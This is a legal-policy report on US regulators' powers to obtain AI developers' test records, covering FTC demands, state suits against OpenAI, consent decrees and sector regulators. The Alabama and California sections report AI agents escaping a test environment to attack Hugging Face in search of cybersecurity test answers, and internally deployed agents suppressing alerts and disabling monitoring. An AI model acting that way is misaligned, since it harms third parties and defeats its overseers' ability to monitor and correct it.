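A recipient of an FTC demand can avoid the usual wait for a court hearing if it can show that the FTC is punishing it for its speech. Media Matters did so in 2025. In November 2023, it had reported that companies' advertisements were appearing next to antisemitic posts on the social network X. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Federal judges blocked both states' demands as probable retaliation.

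The FTC followed in May 2025 with a 16-page CID. It covered Media Matters' editorial methods, budgets and communications with other groups, but didn't explain, as required, what violation the FTC was investigating. Ferguson had earlier promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. Media Matters asked the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, and sued when the agency refused.

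To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that Media Matters would probably succeed and blocked the CID. In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to deny the FTC's request to lift her order during the appeal. The majority held that Media Matters could challenge the CID before any enforcement case because the CID was already doing damage. Partner groups had stopped talking to Media Matters, and its editors were avoiding some stories about the FTC. Judge Walker dissented, calling the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

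The case never reached a final ruling. The appeals court heard arguments on 13 April 2026, and a week later the FTC moved to drop its appeal (ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026)). The FTC said it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three advertising agencies (MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026)), but Media Matters (2026) says the FTC expected to lose. In a settlement, the FTC promised never to reissue the demand or send a substantially similar one.

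Other recipients have tried the same approach. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sued over a CID. The FTC dropped the CID on 16 April, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, but NewsGuard continued its case, arguing that the advertising settlement was itself retaliation. In October the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). A Supreme Court ruling for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre may also have made early challenges easier. Media Matters cited that ruling in support of its own case (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

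Anthropic could try to argue retaliation too. It has criticised the administration publicly, and Judge Lin has found that other parts of the government punished it for doing so. It also told investors that it expected to keep receiving more than its share of government scrutiny. But the FTC sent a CID to OpenAI on the same day, and the safety incidents gave the agency an ordinary reason to ask questions. The D.C. Circuit emphasised how unusual the Media Matters facts were, and warned that even Media Matters faced "daunting legal hurdles" before a final win. Anthropic would also need evidence that the demand was already interfering with its speech.

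METR might find that last part easier to prove. It publishes research on AI companies and depends on their cooperation, so a sweeping demand for its correspondence could make developers reluctant to share information with it. METR would still have to show that the FTC acted because of something METR had said.

### The FTC's policy and the President

The FTC's interest in AI safety has changed with the administration's. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders and of investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC cited the plan when it cancelled the Rytr order. By autumn 2026, Curi was describing the new investigation as one of several steps the administration had taken to appear firm with AI companies. Ferguson was arguing that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, and he was also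 sceptical of developers who ask for safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits to AI development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld limits on the President's power to remove its commissioners. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 anyway. That September, the Supreme Court let the removal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, take effect while her lawsuit continued. A February 2025 executive order also requires agencies, including the FTC, to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. Ferguson now co-chairs the President's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

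A President who wants a developer's test records can therefore probably get the FTC to ask for them, at least while the President's allies run the agency. The President could also use that influence to end an investigation of a company that has settled its differences with the White House, whatever its test records contain.

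## What can state attorneys general demand?

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can order an AI developer to hand over its existing test records, including those for unreleased models. Like the FTC, they probably can't order new tests during an investigation, though a judge might order them if a state won a lawsuit. Ten states sued OpenAI in 2026. The attorneys general rely on consumer-protection law, the ordinary rules of litigation and, in OpenAI's case, their duty to supervise charities, so they don't need an AI statute.

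### Investigative subpoenas

Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices in some form, and its attorney general can usually subpoena a company before deciding whether to sue. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering advertising, health data, minors, "deep learning models" and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York was acting for a coalition of 42 states. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

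Alabama published its own subpoena in August, after the most serious of that summer's safety incidents. In July, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests. OpenAI must produce every document about the testing that led to the attack, describe the safety measures it used, and produce its policies for running evaluations safely. It must also name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing, and produce the documents about those concerns. One request covers all materials relating to the "pre-release AI model" in the attack, which implies that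 the Attorney General thinks consumer law lets the office demand information about a model consumers have not used.

None of the sixteen requests requires OpenAI to run a new test. As with the FTC's chatbot orders, if OpenAI has nothing on a subject, it can say so. But it must also turn over relevant documents it obtains later, so if it chose to rerun the July evaluation, Alabama could expect the results. Alabama might even argue that "all materials" includes the model's weights, but like the FTC, it would have to explain why records weren't enough.

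A company can also comply slowly or partially. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed 47 days later, alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI did tell investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California says OpenAI refused to give details of the full set.

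### Letters that ask and letters that sound like orders

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025)). They also asked the companies to allow independent third-party audits, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025).

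Pennsylvania's announcement described the letter from 42 attorneys general to AI executives as "demanding" safeguards, but the letter ended with "We respectfully urge you", as quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 Other AGs Turn to AI Execs in Face of Trump EO*. Because the letter was a request, a company could ignore its January deadline without breaking any law, and no court could enforce the requested audits.

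Ignoring the letter from the 42 attorneys general could still be expensive later. It listed laws that the companies might be violating, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know. For example, Florida, which signed the letter, imposes civil penalties for an unfair practice only if the company knew or should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive. The letter would be useful evidence of that.

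A second letter, in August 2026, was blunter. According to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), a group of states demanded that OpenAI "cease and desist" from the kind of testing that led to the July attack until it could show that it could test safely. Despite the wording, OpenAI had no legal duty to stop. Alabama's subpoena later that month did create a legal duty, but only to provide information.

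### Supervising OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and since its beneficiaries usually can't sue, the attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar duty towards charities that hold assets in that state.

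When OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, both states reviewed the plan. They had a lot of bargaining power because a legal challenge could have delayed the restructuring. According to Florida's later lawsuit, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. OpenAI dropped the original plan, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a new one in return for commitments from the company.

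The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can halt a release even if the model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair can't sit on the company's board, though he can attend board meetings.

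These commitments give the foundation, rather than either state, the power to examine and stop a model. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation access to the company's advanced research and AI models when it reasonably needs them. The attorney general gets quarterly meetings with senior company staff, meetings with foundation board members twice a year, and "timely information" about operations and progress towards the mission. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of certain changes, such as a sale of control, and pay for any experts the state hires to review them. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither state obtained a right to see test results, access a model or be notified of a release.

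The attorneys general could still learn about unreleased models indirectly. California could put the committee's latest safety reviews on the agenda for a quarterly meeting. It also kept all its existing powers when it signed, and its charity law lets the attorney general demand records and investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purpose. Since the committee oversees development as well as release, its minutes may show what it knew about a model OpenAI uses only in-house, though they would contain little if the committee had asked few questions.

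Outside groups disagreed about how much the states had won. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, welcomed the rule about directors and the mission as a critical requirement. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found important questions unanswered about the safeguards for the foundation's independence. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the models involved in the July attack, nine months later, because they were still in testing. The committee could have required better safeguards for the tests only if it had known they were needed.

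This power also does nothing about developers such as Google and Meta, which no charity controls.

### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames ChatGPT for harms including suicides and help given to mass shooters. It treats inadequate safety testing as both an unfair practice and negligence. Its main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

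Much of this comes from news articles and interviews with former employees. Florida would get the underlying records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It could ask for the GPT-4o test plan, the results, the messages between Altman and the safety team, and any record of tests that staff dropped for lack of time. Those records might also help OpenAI if they showed that a week was enough for the tests it had planned. Florida would find it harder to get tests of an unreleased model, because its case is about a product that Floridians use.

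On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts, also alleging that the company had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa's petition cites parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged a child's suicide or told a teenager that a fatal combination of drugs was safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for minors. It has reason to take the suits seriously, since Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

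### California and the July attack

California's suit of 16 November challenges how OpenAI tests its models. The state alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from experimental models, ran them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and told the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies' mistakes are rarely a defence, but they could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

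California relies on its ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Nuisance law fits an unreleased model better than consumer law does, because the state doesn't have to find a customer whom the model deceived or injured. It can argue instead that the testing endangered anyone with a computer on the internet. OpenAI could answer that nuisance law developed to deal with problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads, and that a judge shouldn't use it to regulate AI research.

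Discovery in this case could reach much further than in Florida's. The state can plausibly ask for the logs of the July evaluation, the design of the test environment, the monitoring alerts that staff missed, and details of all 80 or so incidents. It could also ask about models in everyday use at OpenAI, because the complaint cites the company's own report that agents deployed internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

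California might also be able to test the model, because the state's discovery law, like the federal rule, lets a party ask to test the other side's electronic information. A judge who allowed this would probably require the state's experts to work on OpenAI's premises because of what the model did last time. OpenAI would argue that the logs already show what happened. California's best answer would be that logs can't show whether the model would do it again with the new safeguards in place.

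### What the states want judges to order

Florida asks the judge to ban the practices described in its complaint, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing", but it doesn't request any particular test. To enforce a ban in those words, the judge would have to define adequate testing, or the two sides would have to negotiate a definition in a settlement.

Some of the eight states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Of the states' demands, this comes closest to compulsory testing before release, since OpenAI would need evidence of alignment before it could continue development. A judge is also least likely to grant this demand, because there is no accepted test of alignment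 with human values and a ban on a line of research goes far beyond the harm to children at the centre of these cases.

California is seeking orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. These could require better isolation and monitoring of dangerous tests, or an outside check that the isolation works. They could also mean fewer tests, at least for a while. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only about $400,000, but it would be far larger if the judge counted each misled customer. The state's claim for any profits from the alleged violations could matter more than these penalties.

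### Objections to state power

A developer may object that one state shouldn't decide how a product works for the whole country. Florida answers that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state and earns millions of dollars there, which is a strong basis for a Florida court to hear claims about harm to Floridians. The Supreme Court has also allowed state rules with large effects elsewhere. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

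The objection is stronger against an order about how models are developed. OpenAI could give Iowans a ChatGPT with stricter filters, but it couldn't train a separate frontier model for Iowa. A Kansas judge who restricted self-improving models would be controlling research in San Francisco that may never lead to a product in Kansas. California doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI is headquartered there and promised in 2025 to stay.

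The federal government has tried to displace state AI rules. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its authority to override them, and 24 attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)). That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the suits against OpenAI rely on general laws that also apply to car dealers and pharmacies. Florida disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Congress could override these laws, but only with a statute broad enough to cover ordinary consumer protection, which would be much harder to pass than a ban on AI-specific rules.

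A 2026 Supreme Court ruling may help some recipients of state subpoenas. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres for records that included donors' names. The group sued in federal court, arguing that the demand was already scaring supporters away. Lower courts told it to wait until a state court had enforced the subpoena, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favour.

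The decision makes it easier for a developer to get into federal court early, but to win, the developer would still need to show that the subpoena was interfering with its freedom of speech or association. That would be harder to show for a demand for red-team logs, which doesn't expose anything like a donor list. Alabama's request for the names of employees who raised safety concerns comes closer, since staff may stop speaking up if they expect a state investigator to learn who they are. But that complaint belongs to the employees, and OpenAI would look inconsistent making it for them while withholding the concerns they raised. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would have a better chance of winning a challenge.

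## Can a settlement impose repeated independent assessments?

A settlement can require repeated independent assessments if the company agrees. FTC settlements have often required a company to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. But those assessors check privacy and data security, and no FTC order is publicly known to require an assessor to test a frontier model. The closest precedent is a 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had to test some automated systems before using them but could do the testing itself. There is also reason to doubt how much outside assessors find.

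### How a consent decree works

A consent decree is a settlement with binding duties, issued as an agency or court order. FTC staff investigate, draft a complaint and show it to the company, which can then settle instead of fighting. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations in its settlement, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, and gave up its right to appeal. The FTC usually asks for public comment on a proposed order before making it final, as it did with *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (FTC, 2011).

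By default, an agency order lasts 20 years and a court order has no end date, according to *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026). The 20-year term of Rite Aid's order restarts if the government sues the company for violating it, unless the suit fails.

Rite Aid chooses and pays the assessor, but an FTC official can reject the choice. The company must give the assessor all relevant material except legally privileged material, such as its lawyers' advice. The assessor has to keep its working papers for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request, even if they contain trade secrets. Rite Aid sends the FTC the first assessment and keeps the later ones in case the agency asks for them. The public sees at most redacted versions of the assessments.

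A government that wants test data may get more from the settlement's monitoring clause. Under Rite Aid's, the FTC can demand documents and sworn answers on 14 days' notice. It can also use most of the evidence-gathering tools of a federal lawsuit without a judge's permission, including testing the other side's electronic information. If a developer signed the same clause, the FTC could argue that it had a right to test the model itself, as long as the test helped show whether the developer was obeying the order.

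X, formerly Twitter, is subject to a similar clause. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) calls the clause a standing subpoena power. X says it has answered more than 200 demand letters and produced over 22,000 documents since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

The FTC can't fine a company for a first violation, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains, but it can seek penalties once an order is in place. In 2018 the maximum was $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued. A year-long breach would cost about $15 million if a judge counted it by the day, and much more if each misled customer counted as a violation. Facebook's $5 billion penalty equals about 120,500 violations at the 2018 maximum, far fewer than the company's billions of users.

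### Google, Facebook and Twitter

In 2011 Google settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. According to the FTC, this was its first settlement to require a comprehensive privacy programme. The settlement also required Google to undergo independent privacy audits for 20 years.

In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order by misleading users about who could see their data and by failing to run an adequate privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion under the *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019). It also accepted much stricter duties, which the FTC adopted over two dissents in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (FTC, 2020).

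Facebook now has to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it. If the risk is material, staff must write a report that includes any safeguards they knew of but didn't use, and their reasons for not using them. Every quarter the company's compliance officers send these reports to the chief executive and the assessor, and the FTC can ask for them too.

This review is the closest requirement in the privacy orders to a test before each model release, but Facebook's own staff conduct it. Because the reports are quarterly, the assessor may not see one until after the launch.

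After hackers broke into Twitter, a first order in 2011 required an outside assessment of the company's security programme every two years. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million to settle claims that it had collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and then used them to target advertisements. The Justice Department said Twitter would also have to write a privacy review before launching any product that collects private information, and test its safeguards regularly. These duties run until 2042, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

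### Rite Aid's duty to test and delete

The Rite Aid order contains the most detailed testing duty. It bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid must test any other automated biometric surveillance system, such as voice recognition, under realistic conditions before using it on customers, and at least every 12 months after that. The tests must measure how often the system is wrong and whether it makes more mistakes about people of a particular race, sex or age. The company can't use a system without good scientific evidence that it is likely to be accurate.

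An AI developer could agree to a clause with the same structure. However, the FTC left the biometric testing to Rite Aid itself. The outside assessor reviews only information security, which is odd given that the case was about untested facial recognition. The FTC can still demand the test results, which Rite Aid must keep for five years.

The order also required Rite Aid to delete the photos and videos it had used for facial recognition, along with any "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid had 45 days to do this and had to confirm it under penalty of perjury. A similar order could harm a frontier developer far more than a fine. If the developer had trained a model on unlawfully collected data, it might have to destroy the whole model, even if that data were a tiny part of the training set. Deletion would leave the government with no model to test,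 but the threat of it might persuade a developer to accept testing instead.

Rite Aid was in bankruptcy at the time, and Biometric Update wrote that Rite Aid's debtors probably wanted to resolve the matter quickly. A rich AI company would bargain harder over a settlement.

### Do the assessors find anything?

Facebook's assessor reported that the company's privacy controls were adequate during the period when Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on millions of users. Critics said that assessors relied too heavily on what managers told them, and the standard wording of older orders allowed this. For example, a 2016 FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, required the assessor to explain how the company's safeguards met or exceeded the requirements and to certify that they worked. It didn't require a list of weaknesses or prohibit the assessor from relying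 on management's word.

Other companies got into trouble while under assessment. Rite Aid had been subject to outside audits every two years since 2010, yet the FTC (2023) alleged that it had carried out many security checks on its suppliers orally and lacked records to support them. Auditors had several chances to notice this. Twitter, not its assessor, discovered and disclosed its misuse of phone numbers. The assessor had some excuse, because the 2011 order barred Twitter from misleading users about privacy but required outside assessments only of its security programme. These cases may make assessments look worse than they are, since the public doesn't hear about problems that an assessor spots and the company quietly fixes.

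The 2019 Facebook settlement dealt with several of these complaints. The assessor now has to identify gaps, cite specific evidence for each conclusion and state that it did not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook can't remove the assessor without a majority vote of a new committee of independent directors. The committee meets the assessor at least once a quarter, partly without management present.

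How much this changed is hard to tell. In *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (Facebook, 2020), the company wrote that the agreement had changed how it worked and built products, but it published this in the month the order took effect. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, was still breaking its obligations, and said that the new assessor had found several gaps in the privacy programme. That is some evidence that the assessor had become more willing to report problems, though the company apparently hadn't fixed enough of them.

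X's assessments went better, by X's own account. The accounting firm EY resigned as assessor in early 2023, and its FTC-approved replacement, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025. X's petition quotes only favourable lines from the report, including one that X's leaders had "emphasized" their promotion of a privacy-minded culture. That sounds more like something managers told the assessor than something the assessor tested.

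### What the FTC can put in an order

The FTC needs reason to believe a company has broken the law before it issues a complaint, so it can't go straight from a section 6(b) study to a decree. A developer that has made no false claims and hurt no consumers has little reason to sign one.

Once there is a violation, a settlement's terms can go beyond the facts of the case, which the FTC calls "fencing-in" relief. In an online question session about the Buzz case, the FTC (2011) said it used such terms to address privacy concerns beyond the specific facts of a complaint. The terms must still be reasonably related to the violation. If a developer lied about testing for biological weapons, the FTC could probably justify requiring tests for other dangerous abilities, but it would struggle to justify tests for political bias.

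An order must also be specific enough to enforce. The leading case is *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018). File-sharing software on a LabMD billing manager's work computer had exposed the personal details of 9,300 people, and the FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The Eleventh Circuit threw the order out because it was too vague to enforce.

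Judge Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out some security measure. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs the measure, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right. If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, the agency could keep adding measures until the court was in effect managing the business. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

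The LabMD ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it concerned an order that the company had fought. A company that settles usually gives up the right to appeal, so the FTC can get terms by agreement that it might not win at trial. But a judge could still refuse to punish a company for breaking a vague clause it had agreed to. The Rite Aid order is more specific than LabMD's, at least on security, where it requires the company to scan its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and have staff or contractors try to break into them every year.

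### Reopening old orders

The FTC can change or cancel an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if it decides the public interest requires it. If the company objects, the FTC must explain the proposed change and give the company 30 days to answer.

The order against Rytr, which banned it from selling any AI service for generating reviews, lasted just over a year. The FTC cancelled it with Rytr's consent on 22 December 2025, in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. According to Inside Privacy, this was the FTC's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan. By then the FTC had a new majority, which concluded that the original complaint hadn't described a violation. In that complaint, the FTC never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit.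 The new majority also concluded that the order did not benefit consumers and so placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

But the same document says the FTC will continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". A decree based on a company's false claims about safety tests would therefore be less likely to be cancelled than one based on what third parties might do with a model.

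X wants its order cancelled too, or at least terminated by the end of 2026. It argues that the people responsible have left, that other privacy laws already cover the same issues, and that the order takes engineers away from AI work at a group of companies that includes xAI. It puts the cost so far at nearly $17 million, or a little over $4 million a year. The order involves a lot of paperwork, but the expense would be minor for a frontier developer.

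The petition has divided commenters. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, sees merit in many of X's arguments and finds no good reason for orders to last 20 years by default. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) says that X hasn't met the standard for setting an order aside, and that cancelling it would look like a political pardon for a company connected to the Trump administration. Senator Markey's office points out that the 2022 vote was unanimous and that the two Republican commissioners called the result an "excellent settlement". Comments closed on 2 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission closes public consultation on X Corp. petition* (2026). No decision had appeared by 5 December.

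The FTC can also reopen an order to make it stricter, as it proposed to do with Meta's in 2023. Meta went to court to block the change. Because the terms could become stricter later, a developer has a reason to refuse a decree or ask for a shorter one.

### What a decree for new models would need

Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, then releases one without testing it. The FTC alleges deception, and the developer agrees to settle. Several developers publicly promised in 2026 to hire outside auditors, and breaking that promise could support a deception claim just as well.

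The decree has to define "new model". If it covers only what the developer calls a new model, the developer may release the next one as an "update", but covering every change to the weights would require tests of minor fixes. A threshold based on a score in a named test might work better, though a developer could try to keep a model just under it. The FTC would also want to cover models used only in-house, and the developer would reply that it had made no promise to customers about those.

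A duty to carry out "adequate testing" would fail for the same reason as LabMD's "reasonably designed" programme. The decree should name the tests, set a minimum amount of expert effort and require the developer to provide a version of the model without its safeguards. A judge could enforce these terms, but some of the tests would probably be useless within a year or two of a 20-year order. One solution is to let the assessor update the list every year. The developer might object that a private contractor was rewriting its legal duties, so it would need to agree to this in advance, perhaps with a right to appeal to the FTC.

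An assessment every two years would be too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want new releases to trigger fresh reviews. The decree should therefore require an assessor's report on each covered model. Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on the company for their income, and suggest waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. The FTC could go further by choosing the assessor itself and having the developer pay.

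Legal privilege is a less obvious weakness. Under wording like Rite Aid's, the developer could have its lawyers commission the most worrying tests and then claim that the results are privileged legal advice. The decree could state that test results are never privileged, whoever ordered the tests, but the developer's lawyers would strongly oppose that provision.

The decree must also stop the developer from releasing the model until the FTC has had time to read the report. A fixed wait of, say, 14 days is easy to enforce, but it would be much harder to enforce a rule that the model must pass the assessment. The Rite Aid order requires evidence from methods that experts generally accept. Experts don't agree on how to show that a model is safe, so a judge could again face two experts with opposite opinions.

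Finally, the penalty has to be large enough to deter violations. If the developer released a model 30 days early and a judge counted one violation a day, the penalty at the 2018 maximum would be about $1.2 million. A developer in a close race with a competitor might willingly pay that. The decree could set a much larger sum in advance, or the FTC could ask for a court order, which would let a judge also hold the developer in contempt for violating it.

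A settlement still needs an agency willing to enforce it. Facebook's settlement gave the Justice Department the same right as the FTC to monitor the company and approve its assessor. A similar term in an AI developer's settlement would help if only the FTC lost interest, but not if the President told both agencies to leave the company alone.

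## Which sector regulators in the United States can already demand AI test data?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal bank supervisors and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can all demand test data on AI without first reaching a settlement or proving a violation. The FDA has the strongest position because it can keep a medical device off the market until the maker produces good enough evidence. But these agencies regulate only particular uses of AI or particular kinds of company. If a bank or device maker builds a frontier model into its product, the regulator usually has to ask that company, rather than the model's developer, for test records, and the company may not have the most important ones.

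### Medical devices: approval before sale

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions for products such as wellness apps. The maker usually has to apply to the FDA before selling a new device that carries more than a low risk. Most applicants use the 510(k) route, showing that their device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

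The FDA can refuse an application that lacks the required evidence, so the maker has to run the test or give up selling the product. The agency therefore doesn't have to argue about whether a demand for "information" includes a new experiment, which is the weak point of the Defense Production Act and of the FTC's powers.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, FDA asks device makers to describe the model and its training data, test the model on separate data, and plan how they will monitor it after sale. The maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, would report how many strokes the program missed, how many healthy scans it flagged, and whether it did worse for women or on one brand of scanner. The draft also includes an example of a 510(k) application's public summary containing a model card, which briefly describes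 what a model does and how well it performs. Patients could therefore see some of the results, whereas most of what companies tell BIS or the FTC stays confidential.

The FDA has put the final guidance on the lower-priority "B-list" of its agenda. Even final FDA guidance doesn't create legal duties, the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but an applicant who ignores it still has to convince the reviewers some other way.

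A significant change to a device normally requires a new application, which works poorly for AI because developers may retrain a model every few months. Since 2022, the FDA has had statutory power to approve a plan for changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for AI. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong.

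For example, the stroke program's maker might plan to retrain it twice a year on new scans. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no drop for any age group. If a version passes, the maker can release it without another application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that makers can use such plans in all three application routes, but that some changes still need a new submission. Teaching the program to look for tumours would presumably require one.

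A consent decree on model testing would have to settle which updates need fresh tests. A change plan handles this well because the two sides agree on the test and the pass mark beforehand. It works less well for a maker that rents a frontier model from another company, because the maker can't promise how it will test changes that it doesn't control and may not hear about. The maker would need a contract requiring the other company to keep the old version running until the maker had tested the new one.

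The FDA can also order a maker to study certain devices after they go on sale, including those whose failure would probably cause serious harm. This is one of the few clear federal powers to order new tests of an AI product.

Mark and Scher see the FDA's staged review of new drugs as a possible template for regulating frontier AI. Officials would be involved throughout development, so a dangerous ability would be less likely to surprise them after approval. The FDA can't do this for a general-purpose model today, because such a model isn't a drug and usually isn't a medical device.

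### Banks: inspection

Bank supervisors generally inspect a bank's models rather than approve them before use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its examiners can by law examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have similar powers over other banks. Examiners visit regularly, whether or not they suspect a problem. They can ask to see a model, the tests the bank ran on it, and staff emails debating the results. Banks have good reason to cooperate because the same agencies decide whether they may merge or expand.

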